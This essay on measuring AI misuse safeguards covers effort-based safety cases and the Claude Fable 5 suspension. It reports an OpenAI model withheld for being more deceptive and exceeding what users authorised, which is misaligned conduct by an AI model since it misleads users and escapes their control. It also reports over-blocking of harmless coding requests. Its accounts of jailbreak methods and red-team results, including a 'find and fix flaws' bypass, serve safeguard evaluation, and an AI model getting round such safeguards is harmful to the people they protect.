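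Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps needed to cause the harm. Testers then try to get useful answers to them, in any order and with any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer then plots how many requests each tester had fulfilled after each hour of work, combines these curves, and extends the trend to longer periods.

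Constant account bans would interrupt the testers, so the developer accounts for the effect of bans separately. Testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them, and the developer adds a time penalty on each occasion. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

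The next step converts time into harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage if one succeeds (D), how long people will persist, and the chance p(t) that someone who works for time t succeeds. Then

expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t)

where the average covers all the lengths of time that people are willing to spend. The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and again for the assistant with its safeguards. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

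Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Without them, a person who makes Q requests a day finishes r requests in r/Q days. With them, the same person also spends E(r) days getting past the safeguards, so

p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

The person reaches the same chance of success later, and more people will have given up by then. (The paper's formula for a world without the assistant contains a misprint. It uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, which would make the added harm come out at zero or below.)

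The developer releases the assistant only if the added harm is below the threshold. Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk is heading above the threshold.

### A worked estimate

Suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year and, after the first two weeks, half of those still trying give up every month. All the numbers in this example are invented, because Clymer and colleagues keep their settings in an online tool. Counting from the two-week point, the project takes ten months without an assistant. With an unprotected assistant, it takes four months and 120 requests, at one request a day. Testers need an average of three-quarters of a day to get each request past the safeguards, which adds 90 days. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and a success causes $100 million of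 damage.

| Situation | Months needed | People who finish per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 | 0.1 | $1.0 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4 | 6.25 | $62.5 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 7 | 0.8 | $7.8 million |

The protected assistant adds about $6.8 million a year. If the threshold is $10 million, the developer can release it. The next table shows the effect of making one input at a time worse by a factor of two.

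| Change | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $6.8 million |
| Twice the attempts, twice the damage or twice the chance of success | $13.7 million |
| Safeguards add 1.5 months, not 3 | $21.1 million |
| Project takes 2 months with an unprotected assistant, not 4 | $30.3 million |
| Half of the people give up every two months, not every month | $57.1 million |

Persistence has the largest effect because it applies to every month of the project, and red-teaming does not measure it. If half of the people gave up every 33 days instead of every 30, the added harm would be $10.3 million and the assistant would fail. Nobody knows the habits of such people to within 10%. A cautious developer could demand safeguards strong enough for the two-month case, which would have to add about 5.2 months instead of 3. (The order of the inputs could change if people gave up in a different pattern, for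 example if most quit early and a few never did.)

### Whether testers resemble attackers

The 90-day figure is useful only if real attackers would need at least as long. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring testers for their skill at evading safeguards and giving them at least the money and information that a novice would have. Testers earn a bonus for success, own no shares in the developer and lose their place if they do much worse than the others. Members of the public can also take part and earn money for each request they fulfil.

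Such testers are probably better than the average novice, but far more people will use the assistant, and only one of them has to find a method and share it. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given month, a team of 20 testers has a 2% chance, while 10,000 users are almost certain to find one. Testing therefore has to continue after release, and testers may search the internet for other people's jailbreaks or buy them. Anthropic already invites outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

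Attackers can also use AI. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) found that attack success depends on how capable the attacker is relative to the target model. People may therefore find future models harder to break, while better open models increase the risk to systems already in use. If human testers estimate in January how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard, their estimate could be too high by June if anyone can then download a more capable model to carry out the attack.

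### How fast a method spreads

Evasion time can drop to almost nothing when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. In the worked example, the added harm would then rise from $6.8 million to $61.5 million a year, though not immediately, because people would still need months to finish their projects. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly removes all protection, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month would have enough time.

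However, the month begins only when the developer learns of the jailbreak. If the jailbreak has already circulated privately for two and a half months, the repair comes after three and a half months, which is too late in this simulation. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests that some capable groups hold back their methods until better models come out. This is conjecture, but if it is true, a plan that relies on seeing new methods early would fail.

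The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt, although news of an easy method could attract more. It concerns harms that take months to bring about. Clymer and colleagues accept that a developer probably could not respond in time to a harm that takes only days, and leave that problem open.

### Layers that fail together

Most deployed assistants have several safeguards. A developer who tests each one separately can multiply their failure rates to get a combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose two filters each let through 10% of harmful prompts. If their failures are independent, the pair lets through 1%. But if both filters miss the same prompts, for example because those prompts are in a language neither filter handles, the pair lets through 10%, no better than either filter alone.

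Most real pairs lie somewhere between these cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate for two safeguards that see the same prompts:

share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that pass each safeguard, and ρ is the correlation between the safeguards' failures. If each share is 10% and the correlation is 0.6, then 1% + 0.6 × 9%, or 6.4%, of attacks pass both. A developer who simply multiplied the two shares would get 1%, underestimating the successful attacks more than sixfold. The second safeguard still reduces the rate from 10% to 6.4%.

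Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open models, using 100 harmful requests. On the main model, Vicuna-7B, an adaptive attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. Adding a separate model to classify prompts and answers cut the success rate to 3%. Taking a vote over several altered copies of the prompt cut it to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

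Multiplying the attack's success rates against the six weaker safeguards gives 14%, which overstates their combined protection, since five of the six have no measurable effect on this attack. Each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack, more attacks succeeded than they had estimated from separate tests, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% they had estimated from separate tests.

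Some harmful requests are easier than others to get answered whatever the safeguard, so these results do not show that the safeguards share a technical flaw. Success on each request had a correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards. For a safety case, the overlap in failures matters more than its cause, and a developer can account for that overlap by attacking the complete system.

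Even the best safeguard's score depended on the attack. One attack got past the classifying model 3% of the time, while another, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past it 19% of the time.

Clymer and colleagues mostly avoid the multiplication error, because their testers face the filters and the refusal training together. They add the time for bans afterwards, and only when a tester would have lost an account. This could still overstate the delay if an attacker can obtain many accounts at once, since each further ban would then add little delay.

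### Safety cases as a condition for release

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for a wider set of risks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour.

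OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back.

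The earlier rule, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, already barred the company from releasing models with "High" capability until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. The newer process starts sooner and calls for a written argument. The November statement is less firm about oversight, since it says only that the company's Safety Advisory Group (an internal group of OpenAI leaders) and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" examine the decisions, which does not commit them to examining every one.

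An estimate of attackers' effort would not have given OpenAI grounds to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model's reported failures need no attacker. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi cites a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, argue that their hypothetical assistant will behave in use as it did in tests, and a developer would need strong evidence of that for a model like Astra. Zvi was unsure whether OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought that the company would be far ahead of present practice if it carried out the plan in full.

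### Useful decisions from uncertain numbers

The main argument for the effort-based approach is that it lets developers act on test results. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that developers can make transparent decisions about release once they have a threshold for how well safeguards must work. In the worked example, the developer can decide whether to release the assistant by comparing $6.8 million with the limit of $10 million, which it could not do from "three-quarters of a day per request" alone. The developer can also use the calculation to compare repairs, such as better filters and stricter identity checks, in the same units. For example, another month of delay would halve the number of people who finish.

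The main argument against this approach is that nobody has good data on the attackers or the harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Mavroudis and Papadatos (2025) worked with a large team to build nine models of cyber risk. Each model needs estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the resulting harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, had to rely partly on a pilot survey. Respondents' median estimates of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold when they were asked to assume that advanced hacking ability became widely available.

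Two versions of another GovAI report show how much such estimates can vary. Both consider an AI system that raises the share of science graduates who could make a dangerous pathogen by ten percentage points. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. In GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, it rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000. The increase in probability is 1.7 times as large in the first version, but the implied death toll per epidemic is lower, at about 1.4 million compared with 2 million.

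The inputs may also affect one another. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about models of this kind, objected that the number of attacks could grow very quickly once they became profitable, and that defenders would respond to heavy losses. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. However, overly cautious values can produce frequent false alarms, which burden the company and may lead people to ignore the model.

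Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That is reasonable if the developer shows how the answer changes with the inputs. A developer without a model still has to guess how many people will try to defeat the safeguards and how long they will persist, and outsiders cannot check that guess unless it is written down. But a single figure such as $6.8 million does not show how easily a change in the inputs could change the decision. The developer should publish the range of inputs for which the assistant stays below the threshold, and should not base a release on an estimate if a 10% error in one input would put the assistant above it.

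## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and public ratings of model safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it worldwide three days later, after the US government restricted access to it. The company published the results of its safeguard tests on the day of release, so readers can compare them with an outside team's later findings.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few vetted partners. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how much capability those safeguards restrict. In 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, the model without safeguards wrote a full working exploit 88.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's best publicly available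 model, did so 8.8% of the time.

Fable 5 screens for cyber misuse in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal signals on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. If it blocks the request, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. On a benchmark that asks models to attack the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. Nobody was trying to avoid detection in these runs.

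### What the tests before release covered

Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from task-specific ones, which get the model to complete a single cyber task. It wrote a set of attack tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill. Most testers used these tasks.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
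| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days; unfinished at release | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, later some multi-step attacks, no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
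| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five on another | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5's safeguards or a close variant | About 20 hours | None |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
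| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single question answered |

No tester found a universal jailbreak, but the bottom row shows the usual weakness of a static test. Thirty known jailbreaks all failed against Fable 5, while AISI's testers, who could invent their own, got it to answer single questions within hours. AISI warned that its timings do not measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because its team was still adapting its methods to long tasks.

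The largest number in the table, 100,000 attempts, is also weaker evidence than it appears. Participants made these attempts in 1,000 hours, an average of one every 36 seconds. They had no programming access to the model, so they could not automate their attacks, and they could not go back a step after a block. The automated attacker could go back, and Trajectory Labs built its own software and spent five days on one attack. Anthropic lists the bounty's limits, including that its public half ran on a different model.

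### Amazon's bypass and the new filter

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

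The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had earlier described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

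The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about excessive blocking when the model was first released.

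Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms, and the block rate means little without one. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests are malicious. A filter that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will also stop about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 100 is correct. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, it will stop about 1,000. Anthropic could describe either filter as blocking 99% of attacks, but programmers would see ten times as many false alarms with the first. The system card's figure for wrongly refused requests, 0.01% without a system prompt, predates the new classifier, so it doesn't include the extra false alarms.

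The 99% also refers only to Amazon's technique, so it is little guide to how the filter will handle an adaptive attack.

### Whether the bypass justified a suspension

The government cited national security, but according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the concern. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5's cyber capabilities had alarmed the administration. After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

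A technical argument for the suspension has to rest on other evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic's own figures. The model behind Fable 5 was about ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to turn a Firefox flaw into a working exploit, so a weakness in its safeguards could be far more serious than the same weakness in an older product. AISI had taken about two days to extend a jailbreak for single questions into one that sometimes worked over several steps. An official who saw Amazon's report on 12 June could not tell from a few minor vulnerabilities how much more the same method might achieve.

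Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the order a misunderstanding. It argued that defenders use the same level of capability every day and can get it from other public models. It added that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

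The comparison with other models is a good answer to concerns about harm from the outputs Amazon obtained, because if Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable 5 does not keep it from anyone. It is a weaker answer to concerns about what else the method could unlock. The direct test would be to try the method on tasks that Mythos 5 completes and Opus 4.8 does not. Anthropic states that the method exposed no such abilities, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who tested the old and new safeguards, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of the center's opinion, although the decision to lift the controls is consistent with it.

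Anthropic described what Amazon had obtained as routine defensive work, which is only partly consistent with Anthropic's own rules. In a list it published in July, finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk, so the description fits the vulnerabilities. But exploit development is listed as a high-risk activity that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so they appear to have failed by allowing the exploit code, even if it gave an attacker nothing new.

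### False assurance or a misread claim

Amazon's result is consistent with the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and with the warning, which Anthropic says it gave at launch, that narrower jailbreaks exist. ALICE's testing had already found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, and a request to find and fix flaws is a borderline request. Someone who read the whole chapter on testing would have expected a bypass of this kind eventually.

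The system card's opening summary is less precise. It describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" without distinguishing narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. The result AISI reached in a few hours fits that description only if "breaking" means something close to a universal jailbreak. The tests themselves therefore did not give false assurance, but a reader who relied on the summary, or on the phrase "thousands of hours", could easily have been falsely reassured.

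Nobody had agreed beforehand how large a bypass would be acceptable. Clymer and colleagues' safety case set a limit on added harm, but Anthropic had published no such limit for Fable 5, only an expectation that its cyber safeguards would hold for several days against top experts. Anthropic observed that developers have no common standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments have none for when to act. There was also no agreement on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how a hacker claimed, shortly after the launch, to have jailbroken the model with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

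### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

A buyer or regulator would also want to know how companies' safeguards compare, which a developer's own tests rarely show. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the main models of four companies with the same attacks. They tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its results apply to the version with the new classifier.

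The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, public code and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All the attacks were static.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the attacks in three rounds, separately for each model and domain. An attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on half of another 24, and finally on 75% of the domain's full set of 72. An attack that passed the last round in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

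| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The last two costs come from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which also lists a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so Timm and colleagues present them as a way to compare models, not as the price a real attacker would pay.

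On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-chosen attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the set to either model. Random and expert attacks tended to succeed on the same models and domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain. A developer could therefore find its weakest domain by random search, which takes less effort. A newer version is not always more robust. None of the ten universal biological jailbreaks that the expert set found in Grok 4.3 worked on Grok 4.5, but the set found at least as many universal jailbreaks as before in every other domain.

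### What a score of zero supports

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three turns no successes in 1,000 random attacks into an upper limit of 3/1,000. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of attacks drawn in the same way would be universal jailbreaks. If the draws had been uniform over 100 million combinations, 0.3% would still leave room for 300,000 working ones. (The researchers in fact spread their draws evenly over 23 basic strategies, so the limit applies to that mixture.)

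The limit does not cover attacks from outside the toolkit, such as a 68th technique or a prompt revised after each refusal. The 500 expert attacks do not support a similar limit of 3/500, because one person chose them deliberately.

The grading is another source of error. An answer counted as harmful only if three automated judges agreed. On 600 answers labelled by people, this method wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so its errors mostly make models look safer than they are. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. The miss rate must be lower for some attacks, because otherwise fewer would have passed on Grok. None of the labelled answers came from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but argue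 that this does not change the ranking.

FAR.AI's static test found no universal jailbreaks for either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Anthropic's automated attacker, which can back up and try again after a block, completed 57% of its cyber tasks on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. The two tests use different tasks, and some of Anthropic's are simple ones with legitimate uses, so the 57% is not a rate of universal jailbreaks. Even so, the adaptive test showed a large difference between the models that the static test did not. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for a later edition because of their cost, and note that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models.

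GPT-5.6 Sol has since been jailbroken in any case. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by someone who worked on the FAR.AI research, refers to a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the results together with version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed kinds should reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet the standard with defences that other companies have already publicly described and deployed, such as independent filters on inputs and outputs and monitors on the model's reasoning. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences improve.

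They state that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model", because it leaves out some jailbreak methods, some kinds of harm and all failures that don't involve misuse. They argue that any model that fails the standard falls short of current best practice. A buyer can therefore use it to rule out a product, but not to approve one.

The 75% threshold can hide serious weaknesses. An attack that works on 53 of 72 requests about biological weapons does not count as universal, and a model with dozens of such attacks would score zero on the leaderboard. Amazon's bypass would not have counted either, because it worked on only a small part of one domain. The threshold does, however, prevent a few doubtful requests or grading errors from producing a failure on their own.

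### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the scale is meant to help developers decide what to fix first. A rater gives each jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. The table uses the descriptions of these scores in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, and its last column applies them to Amazon's bypass, using the facts Anthropic gave.

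| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Close to the model without safeguards | 0, because other models did the same work |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, with no redesign | Low |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack | Probably high, if a plain request to fix code was enough |
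| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | Uncertain: simple, but not widely known in June |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The rater adds the two categories to get an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain carries the most weight, and acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. An easy, well-known jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new therefore cannot get a high rating. Tom's Hardware adds that a problem that scores zero can still be harmful, but the developer should deal with it through its usual policies and security ratings.

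If Anthropic's account is correct, the bypass would have scored zero on the most important criterion of the Forum's scale, which would have supported the company's case against a recall. But the score would not have settled the dispute on 12 June. The government would have had to accept Anthropic's comparison with other models or repeat it, and an official who feared that the method could be extended would have wanted a higher score until someone had checked. The scale could have narrowed the dispute to whether the method gets anything from Fable 5 that other public models cannot provide, which testers can answer. However, a rating applies only to a jailbreak that somebody has found, and a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a model also needs to know how likely worse ones are.

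The baseline for capability gain rises as other tools improve. In a similar draft from July, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Rating a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools is reasonable for a single developer, whose safeguards cannot remove what is already available elsewhere. Across the industry, though, it makes the model with the weakest safeguards the baseline. If models with fewer safeguards count as existing tools, then whatever an attacker can get from Grok 4.5 for $24 adds nothing to the rating of a jailbreak on Fable 5. Each company could then correctly report a low capability gain while the total amount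 of available help kept growing. Minimum standards like FAR.AI's avoid this problem because they apply to the help each model provides, regardless of what its competitors do.

The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet and is taking comments until 21 December 2026, but developers have already begun to report results by severity. In June, Anthropic said that testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September, its system card for the successor, Fable 5.1, reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". That statement would be true even if testers had found several jailbreaks one level below critical, so readers would learn more from the rating of the worst one found.
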